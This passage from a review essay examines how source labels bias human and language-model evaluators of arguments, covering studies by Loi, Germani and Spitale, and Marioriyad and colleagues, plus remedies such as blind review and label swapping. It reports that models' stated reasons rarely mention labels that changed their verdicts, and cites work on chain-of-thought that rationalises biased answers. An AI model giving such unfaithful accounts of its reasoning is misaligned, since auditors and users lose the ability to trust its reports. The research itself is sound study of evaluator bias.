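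### Three questions in one score

Loi thinks the models' written evaluations mix together three questions: whether the source really made the argument, whether the source is credible on the subject, and whether the argument's reasons are good. Doubt that the source made the argument then lowers the models' rating of the reasons.

Loi had assigned the labels, so a model that suspected CODEPINK had not written the national-security argument was right. The sensible response to a false signature is to treat the text as unsigned. The rating should then move towards the blind score, because a false signature does not make the reasoning worse. A suspected forgery could still lower confidence in facts that the reader has to take on trust. A careful evaluator would give that as its reason, without changing its judgement of the logic.

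The evidence for this reading is limited. Loi examined the evaluations for only five pairs of sources, which he picked after seeing the data, and a model's explanation may not describe how it arrived at its score.

He suggests that this behaviour could come from training on human approval. People sometimes praise a speaker for being consistent and sometimes for admitting something inconvenient. A model could learn that both kinds of praise sound sensible without learning when each applies. That would explain why Claude Sonnet 4 used both in the debt-brake conversations, but nobody has tested this explanation.

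### The Taiwan example reread

The most dramatic single case comes from Germani and Spitale. Grok 2 had written a statement that called for recognising Taiwan as a sovereign state, on the basis of democracy and self-determination. When the prompt attributed it to "a person", DeepSeek Reasoner agreed with it at 85%, although it remarked that the statement overlooked the complexities of the One-China policy. When the prompt attributed it to "a person from China", agreement fell to 0%. (Loi describes the 85% as the score without a source, but the neutral label "a person" was present.)

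Germani and Spitale count this as part of an anti-Chinese bias, since the Chinese label lowered average agreement in all four models they tested. Loi reads it as a penalty for a message that does not fit its source, because DeepSeek's stated reason was that a Chinese person should be expected to support the One-China principle.

A bias against Chinese people should lower the model's agreement with any statement attributed to them, whereas a penalty for poor fit should lower it only when the statement conflicts with views the model associates with them. The results across topics mostly favour the second explanation. The Chinese label lowered DeepSeek's agreement by 23 points on the war in Ukraine, but not on Gaza or environmental topics. Average agreement also fell outside international relations, though by less, so a more general bias remains possible.

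In a second Taiwan example, DeepSeek's agreement with a similar statement was 50% when no source was given and 0% when the prompt named DeepSeek as the author. The model's stated objection was that the position contradicted the One-China policy, and its written reasoning showed a conflict between judging the argument and keeping to the Chinese government's view. The label may therefore have prompted the model to answer from that government's point of view. If so, the low score reflects a political judgment of the statement rather than a penalty for an unlikely author.

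A crossed design like Loi's could separate some of these explanations. Researchers could attribute statements for and against Taiwan's independence to people from China and from the United States. A nationality bias would lower agreement with both statements under the Chinese label, while poor fit would lower it only for the statement in favour. They could also attribute the statement in favour to a Chinese citizen known for supporting independence, so that the message fits the source. Agreement should then recover if poor fit was the problem, but stay low if the Chinese label makes the model adopt the government's view.

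Even if poor fit is the right explanation, the result is unfair to the supposed author. CODEPINK has a public record from which a reader can form expectations, but all the reader knows about "a person from China" is a nationality shared by more than a billion people. Loi himself warns that expectations about a source should rest on documented commitments, not stereotypes. Moreover, DeepSeek was asked how far it agreed with the statement, and the case for Taiwan's independence does not depend on who makes it.

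### Do models punish what people reward?

No experiment has given people and models the same surprising messages. In the existing experiments, people gave a candidate credit for telling company workers something they did not want to hear, while GPT-6 Sol rated the national-security argument much lower under an anti-war organisation's name than under a conservative one's. These experiments differ in ways that could by themselves produce this contrast.

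People in the river experiment read a story that explained the candidate's background or audience, and had little reason to doubt that he had given the speech. Loi gave the models a text under the name of an organisation that probably would not have published it. Human readers might also suspect a mistake if they saw a national-security argument on CODEPINK's letterhead. The human experiments also mainly measured opinions about an issue and trust in the speaker, while Loi asked how strong an argument was. People can trust a speaker more for making a surprising statement without finding the reasons any stronger.

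The sources also differ. Parties, campaign groups and their leaders speak for a side, so they go against a group's interest when they depart from its position. In the experiment by Petty and colleagues, that kind of departure surprised participants but did not make them trust the source more. A human reader might therefore give CODEPINK no extra trust, although the experiment gives no reason to expect much less trust either.

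The evidence supports a narrower difference between readers and models. Readers in the river experiment used the speaker's circumstances to work out why he had taken his position, and adjusted their trust accordingly. The models also detected when a message did not fit its source, and Salnikov and colleagues' models may have done the same when they rejected more historical accounts after the country names were swapped. But in the evaluations Loi examined, the models did not establish whether the departure was genuine or what the source would have lost by it. That information should determine whether a surprising message deserves more credit or less.

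## Whether readers notice the influence, and what reduces it

The students in Cohen's study denied that party had influenced them much, although party labels had reversed their preference between two welfare programmes. Readers who do not notice an influence cannot correct for it or warn others about it. A language model's explanation of its verdict may also leave out the source label, even when the label changed the result.

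### What people say influenced them

People notice bias more readily in others than in themselves, a tendency psychologists call the *bias blind spot*. *The Bias Blind Spot* (Pronin, Lin and Ross, 2002) reports three surveys in which people rated themselves as less prone to various biases than the average American, their classmates or other travellers at an airport. In the paper's final study, participants considered a peer's self-serving explanation of a test result biased but saw no bias in their own similar explanations.

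Pronin (2007), in *Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment*, gives two main reasons why people miss their own bias, apart from the wish to think well of themselves. People search their own thoughts for signs of bias, but bias often works outside awareness, so they find none. They also believe they see things as they are, and conclude that anyone who disagrees must be biased.

In *People Claim Objectivity After Knowingly Using Biased Strategies*, Hansen, Gerbasi and colleagues (2014) tested the blind spot with a source label. According to Pacific Standard's *What, Me Biased?*, 74 students in one experiment rated the artistic merit of 80 paintings from 1 to 9. Half of the students first pressed a button that showed an artist's name, which was famous for half of the paintings and taken from a phone book for the rest. Students who saw the names gave higher ratings to the paintings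 with famous names, while students who saw no names rated the two sets equally.

The students who saw names admitted that the procedure invited bias, yet they considered their own ratings as objective as the other group considered theirs. In a second experiment, the researchers warned 85 adults that a famous name could raise their ratings regardless of quality. The names had the same effect, and the participants thought they had been more objective than they had expected to be.

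### What models say influenced them

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, compared models' verdicts with their stated reasons. Six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Qwen3, chose the better text in each of 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of stories, and briefly explained each choice. A sentence after the texts gave each one a source, such as "Response 1 was written by a human author." The researchers then swapped the labels and asked again.

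They measured how far the swap shifted the verdicts and how often the reasons mentioned the label. They define the shift as the share of verdicts that changed, but their tables give a net figure, which can be much smaller. If 20 verdicts in 100 follow the human label and 14 follow the AI label, the net shift is 6 points even though 34 verdicts changed.

On stories, every model favoured the human label over the AI label, by 7 points (Gemini 2.0 Flash) to 45 points (Gemma 3). On factual answers, the shift was 6 or 7 points for GPT-4o, Gemini, Qwen3 and Llama 3. The models mentioned the source label in at most 2% of the reasons they gave.

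A model's failure to mention the labels is stronger evidence of unreported influence when the labels changed more of its verdicts. When swapping the labels reverses a verdict, one of the two verdicts must differ from the one the model would have given without labels. Gemma reversed at least 45 of its 100 story verdicts, so the labels decided at least 45 of its 200 choices (22.5%), but it mentioned them in only 1.5% of its reasons. For GPT-4o's factual answers, the same calculation gives a minimum of only 3%, so a complete absence of mentions is much weaker evidence.

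Marioriyad and colleagues also report an order of preference: expert, human, AI, unknown source. The evidence for the top and bottom of this order is limited. They report the expert label only for GPT-4o on factual answers, where "expert" beat "unknown" by 18 points and "human" beat it by 7. "AI" beat "unknown" by 2 to 4 points in the two models for which they report the comparison. Like the AI label, the label for an unknown source used the word "generated", which may have suggested a machine.

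Other labels show that mentioning a label and following it are different things. The table gives the results for Qwen3.

| Labels on the two texts | Factual answers: net shift | Factual answers: reasons mentioning the label | Stories: net shift | Stories: reasons mentioning the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human or AI | 7 | 2% | 25 | 0% |
| Written in 2025 or in 1950 | 32 | 57% | 29 | 5% |
| Black or white author | 3 | 46% | 5 | 4% |

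Qwen3's reasons for its verdicts on factual answers often included the author's ethnicity, but that label barely changed the verdicts. The date changed its verdicts on stories about as much as those on factual answers, but its reasons for the story verdicts hardly ever included the date. An auditor who read only the reasons would worry about ethnicity rather than the date.

A model's stated reason is weak evidence because the model produces it like any other text, by predicting a plausible continuation. In this experiment, the model had to give its choice before its reason, so the explanation only had to fit a choice already made. Asking for the reasoning first may not help. Marioriyad and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Miles Turpin and colleagues in which models' step-by-step reasoning rationalised answers that a bias had produced.

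The instructions also discouraged any mention of the source, since the models were instructed to give a brief reason and to consider correctness and clarity. Models discuss sources in other settings, such as the written evaluations that Loi examined, but their general statements about sources are no more dependable. At the end of one conversation, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote that an argument's strength should not depend on who makes it. At the end of another, in which its ratings had varied by 0.40 between sources, it wrote that the exchange showed the importance of considering the source.

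These results do not show whether people or models are less aware of source effects, because Hansen and colleagues asked people how objective they had been, whereas Marioriyad and colleagues asked models only why they had chosen a text. In both studies, changing the label revealed an influence that their answers did not.

### Hiding the source

Researchers have tested some remedies on people, some on models and some on neither. The table covers the studies described here.

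| Remedy | Evidence from people | Evidence from models |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the source | Randomised trials show that it changes ratings, with no clear loss of accuracy | It removes the effect of an explicit label, but nobody tested whether accuracy improves |
| Use a fixed rubric | Source effects persist, but no study compared ratings with and without a rubric | The same |
| Tell the evaluator to ignore the source | A warning about bias failed | Instructions failed |
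| Swap the labels and average | No test | Researchers swap labels to measure effects, not to correct them |
| Use several judges | Averaging reduces noise | Judges may share a bias or react in opposite directions |

Most of the evidence on hiding the source comes from academic reviewing. Reviewers know who the author is in single-blind review but not in double-blind review. Blank (1991), in *The Effects of Double-Blind versus Single-Blind Reviewing*, compared the two in an experiment covering 1,498 papers at the *American Economic Review*. Largent and Snodgrass (2016), in *Blind Peer Review by Academic Journals*, explain that the journal assigned every other submission to double-blind review for two years.

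Reviewers were more critical when they did not know the author, and the journal accepted fewer papers. Hiding names made little difference to authors at the best universities or at low-ranked ones. Acceptance rates fell for authors just below the top and for authors outside universities, by more than seven percentage points in some groups. Hiding names therefore seems to have removed a bonus for these authors rather than a penalty for authors at obscure institutions. Information Matters' *Does Double Blind Peer Review Reduce Bias* (2022) describes a similar result, in which the lowest third of research groups gained nothing from double-blind review. Huber and colleagues, by contrast, found a clear penalty for an unknown author.

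In *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017) ran an experiment at a computing conference in which two reviewers who could see the authors' names and two who could not judged each paper. Seeing the names multiplied the odds of a positive review by 1.63 for papers with a famous author, 1.58 for papers from a top university and 2.10 for papers from a top company. A paper from a top company with a 40% chance of a positive review without its authors' names would have about a 58% chance with them.

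Reviewers had also bid for the papers they wanted to read. Those who could see authors' names made 22% fewer bids and tended to bid for papers from top institutions, so the two groups may have differed in their interest in a given paper. The experiment ended before reviewers discussed the papers, so it does not show how many final decisions the names would have changed.

Neither experiment tested whether hiding names leads to better decisions. *Blinded versus Unblinded Review* (Pleskac, Kyung and colleagues, 2025) came closer by comparing single-blind and double-blind reviews of the same 530 conference submissions. Single-blind reviewers, who saw the authors' names, favoured papers with senior co-authors and rated papers with Asian first authors lower than those with white ones. Yet their ratings predicted eventual publication and the quality of poster presentations about as well as double-blind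 ratings did.

Double-blind review did not remove every disparity, since male first authors received slightly higher ratings under both systems, especially double-blind review. Only 40% of the top submissions were the same under both systems, mostly because individual reviewers disagreed so much. In the study that Information Matters describes, reviewers disagreed even more when they could not see names. This added disagreement is not necessarily bad, because reviewers who all give a famous author the same bonus will agree more without being more accurate.

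Removing an author's name does not always conceal their identity. *No Peeking* (Ballantyne and Celniker, 2024) cites success rates for blinding of 53% to 79% from Largent and Snodgrass's review. The American Economic Association ended double-blind review in 2011, partly because reviewers could use search engines to find the author, Inside Higher Ed reported. Clues to identity can also appear throughout a text, as Smirnova, Romero and Teplitskiy (2022) point out in *The bias-reducing effect of voluntary anonymization of authors' identities*.

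Deleting a source label from the prompt removes the label's effect on a model, but the model may still react to the text's style. In Popov's experiment, GPT and Gemini gave texts from their own model families higher scores than expected even when the filename didn't include an author's name.

### Rubrics and instructions

The AlphaGalileo press release on Germani and Spitale's study, *AI evaluates texts without bias—until source is revealed*, recommends making models score evidence, logic, clarity and counter-arguments separately. This advice is untested. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) show that a rating can depend on more than the text even when the rubric is fixed.

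In one experiment, a language model answered a question, read the answers of six invented people and then answered again. Six judge models rated the second answer from 1 ("a clear falsehood or misconception") to 5 (fully truthful), with a definition for every score. They rated it once without the six people's answers and once with them.

The judges rated the same answer differently depending on which six answers they saw. On questions about common false beliefs, Mistral 7B gave higher ratings when it saw six correct answers than when it saw six wrong ones. Gemma 2, Llama 3.1, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 mini did the opposite. This is not purely a source effect, because the six answers contain information about the question as well as about who believes what. Every condition in the experiment included a rubric, so the rubric may have reduced the effect without removing it.

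The evidence from people has the same gap. Huber and colleagues' reviewers answered standard questions, yet the laureate's name still raised their ratings.

Telling evaluators to ignore the source has worked less well. The warning about famous artists did not help Hansen and colleagues' participants. Austrian party names still influenced models told to disregard the party, and the models that Khan and colleagues tested still preferred some news outlets over others when told not to. Tappin and McKay found that thinking harder did not help human readers either, but policy information did. Giving evaluators something to check the content against may therefore work better. Guerra and colleagues' judges rated correct answers 1.59 points higher than wrong ones on average, and 3.30 points higher when they could see the right answer.

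### Swapping labels and adding judges

If a label cannot be hidden, an evaluator can score every text under the same set of labels and average the results. GPT-6 Sol's ratings under the names CODEPINK and College Republicans average 0.499 for the national-security argument and 0.732 for the civil-rights argument. Averaging prevents either text from gaining an advantage from its own label, but the averages may still differ from the scores the texts would get without a name, because both labels may have raised or lowered a score. Averaging also discards any useful information the true source provides, just as hiding it does.

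To test for source influence, AlphaGalileo recommends having a model rate the same text with and without the source and treating a large difference as a warning. This is easy with a model, but a person who rates the same text twice will remember it.

Using several judges reduces random error but does not remove a bias they share. All 13 of Haverals and Martin's models reacted to authorship labels in the same direction. If the judges react in opposite directions, as they did in Guerra and colleagues' experiment, the average can look unbiased only because of which judges are on the panel. Guerra and colleagues therefore recommend reporting each judge's results separately.

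### Why correcting the average is not enough

Another possible remedy is to measure how much a judge favours a source on average and subtract that amount. This works only if the preference is the same for every text. GPT-6 Sol rated arguments under CODEPINK's name about 0.13 lower on average than those under the College Republicans' name, but the gap differed greatly between the two arguments, so adding 0.13 to every CODEPINK score would not make the two sources' scores equal on each argument.

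| Gap between CODEPINK and the College Republicans | Before the correction | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| National-security argument | −0.28 | −0.15 |
| Civil-rights argument | +0.02 | +0.15 |
| Average | −0.13 | 0.00 |

The average gap disappears, but the first text still has a large gap and the second now has a new one. The source-by-text interaction is as large as before. This matters most for judges like Claude Sonnet 5.5, whose reactions to labels in Popov's experiment depended mostly on the text.

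### Should evaluators ignore the source?

Ballantyne and Celniker argue that editors should hide any information that is irrelevant to the reviewer's task, unless hiding it has a significant drawback. They call this rule *presumptive blinding*. Information is irrelevant if it is not good evidence about the question the reviewer has to answer. An author's name can therefore be relevant to a memoir of a scientific career but irrelevant to whether a study's methods are sound.

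If 95% of an author's earlier papers were good, a reviewer who is less reliable than that at telling good papers from bad ones would do better to trust the record. Ballantyne and Celniker answer this argument by saying that reviewers cannot know when a record is this dependable. The record leaves out unpublished papers, topics and collaborators change, and some researchers lower their standards after a promotion. They also cite the evidence that seeing authors' names did not make reviewers more accurate.

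An editorial quoted in Inside Higher Ed's *Rejecting Double Blind* argued that showing authors' names helps reviewers notice conflicts of interest and compare a paper with the author's earlier work. Ballantyne and Celniker answer that editors can make these checks before or after a blind review.

The case for hiding authors' names is weakest when the text gives the evaluator little to check. For example, a reader who cannot check a claim about a city's repair costs loses useful evidence if editors hide the author's name. Ibrahim and colleagues also found that prestige may be roughly accurate evidence for borderline papers, which counts against treating an author's record as irrelevant.

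Loi therefore rejects source-blind evaluation as the default for testimony. He wants evaluators to follow explicit rules and to score separately three things that the models' evaluations mixed together: whether the attribution is authentic, how credible the source is, and how strong the argument is. If an argument combines logic that the evaluator can check with facts that it cannot, the source should affect only how the evaluator judges the facts, and the evaluator should say which parts it judged using the source.

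The rules should also apply the same reasoning to progressive and conservative sources, and to companies and activists. But statements against interest need not all receive the same bonus, because some sources have more to lose than others by making them.

The main difficulty is that Loi's rules require evaluators to separate judgements they tend to mix, and to report their reasons accurately. No experiment described here shows that people or models can do this on request. The rules also make bias harder to detect. An auditor can test an evaluator that is supposed to ignore the source by swapping the labels and treating any systematic change in ratings as a failure. If the source is supposed to matter, the auditor also has to know how large the change should be. Loi accepts that a gap in ratings between sources does not by itself prove a violation, and he leaves turning his principles into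 audit standards to future work. Until such standards exist, a biased evaluator could defend almost any rating by citing the source's interests.

Making judgements in a fixed order could partly solve both problems. Ballantyne and Celniker recommend *sequential unmasking*, in which a reviewer completes one judgement before receiving information that might distort it. An evaluator could rate the reasoning of an unsigned text, then learn the author's name before judging whether the factual claims are true. Guerra and colleagues suggest a similar order for model judges but did not test it. A model could give the first rating in a separate request that omits the name, so the rating would not depend on the model's ability to ignore the name.
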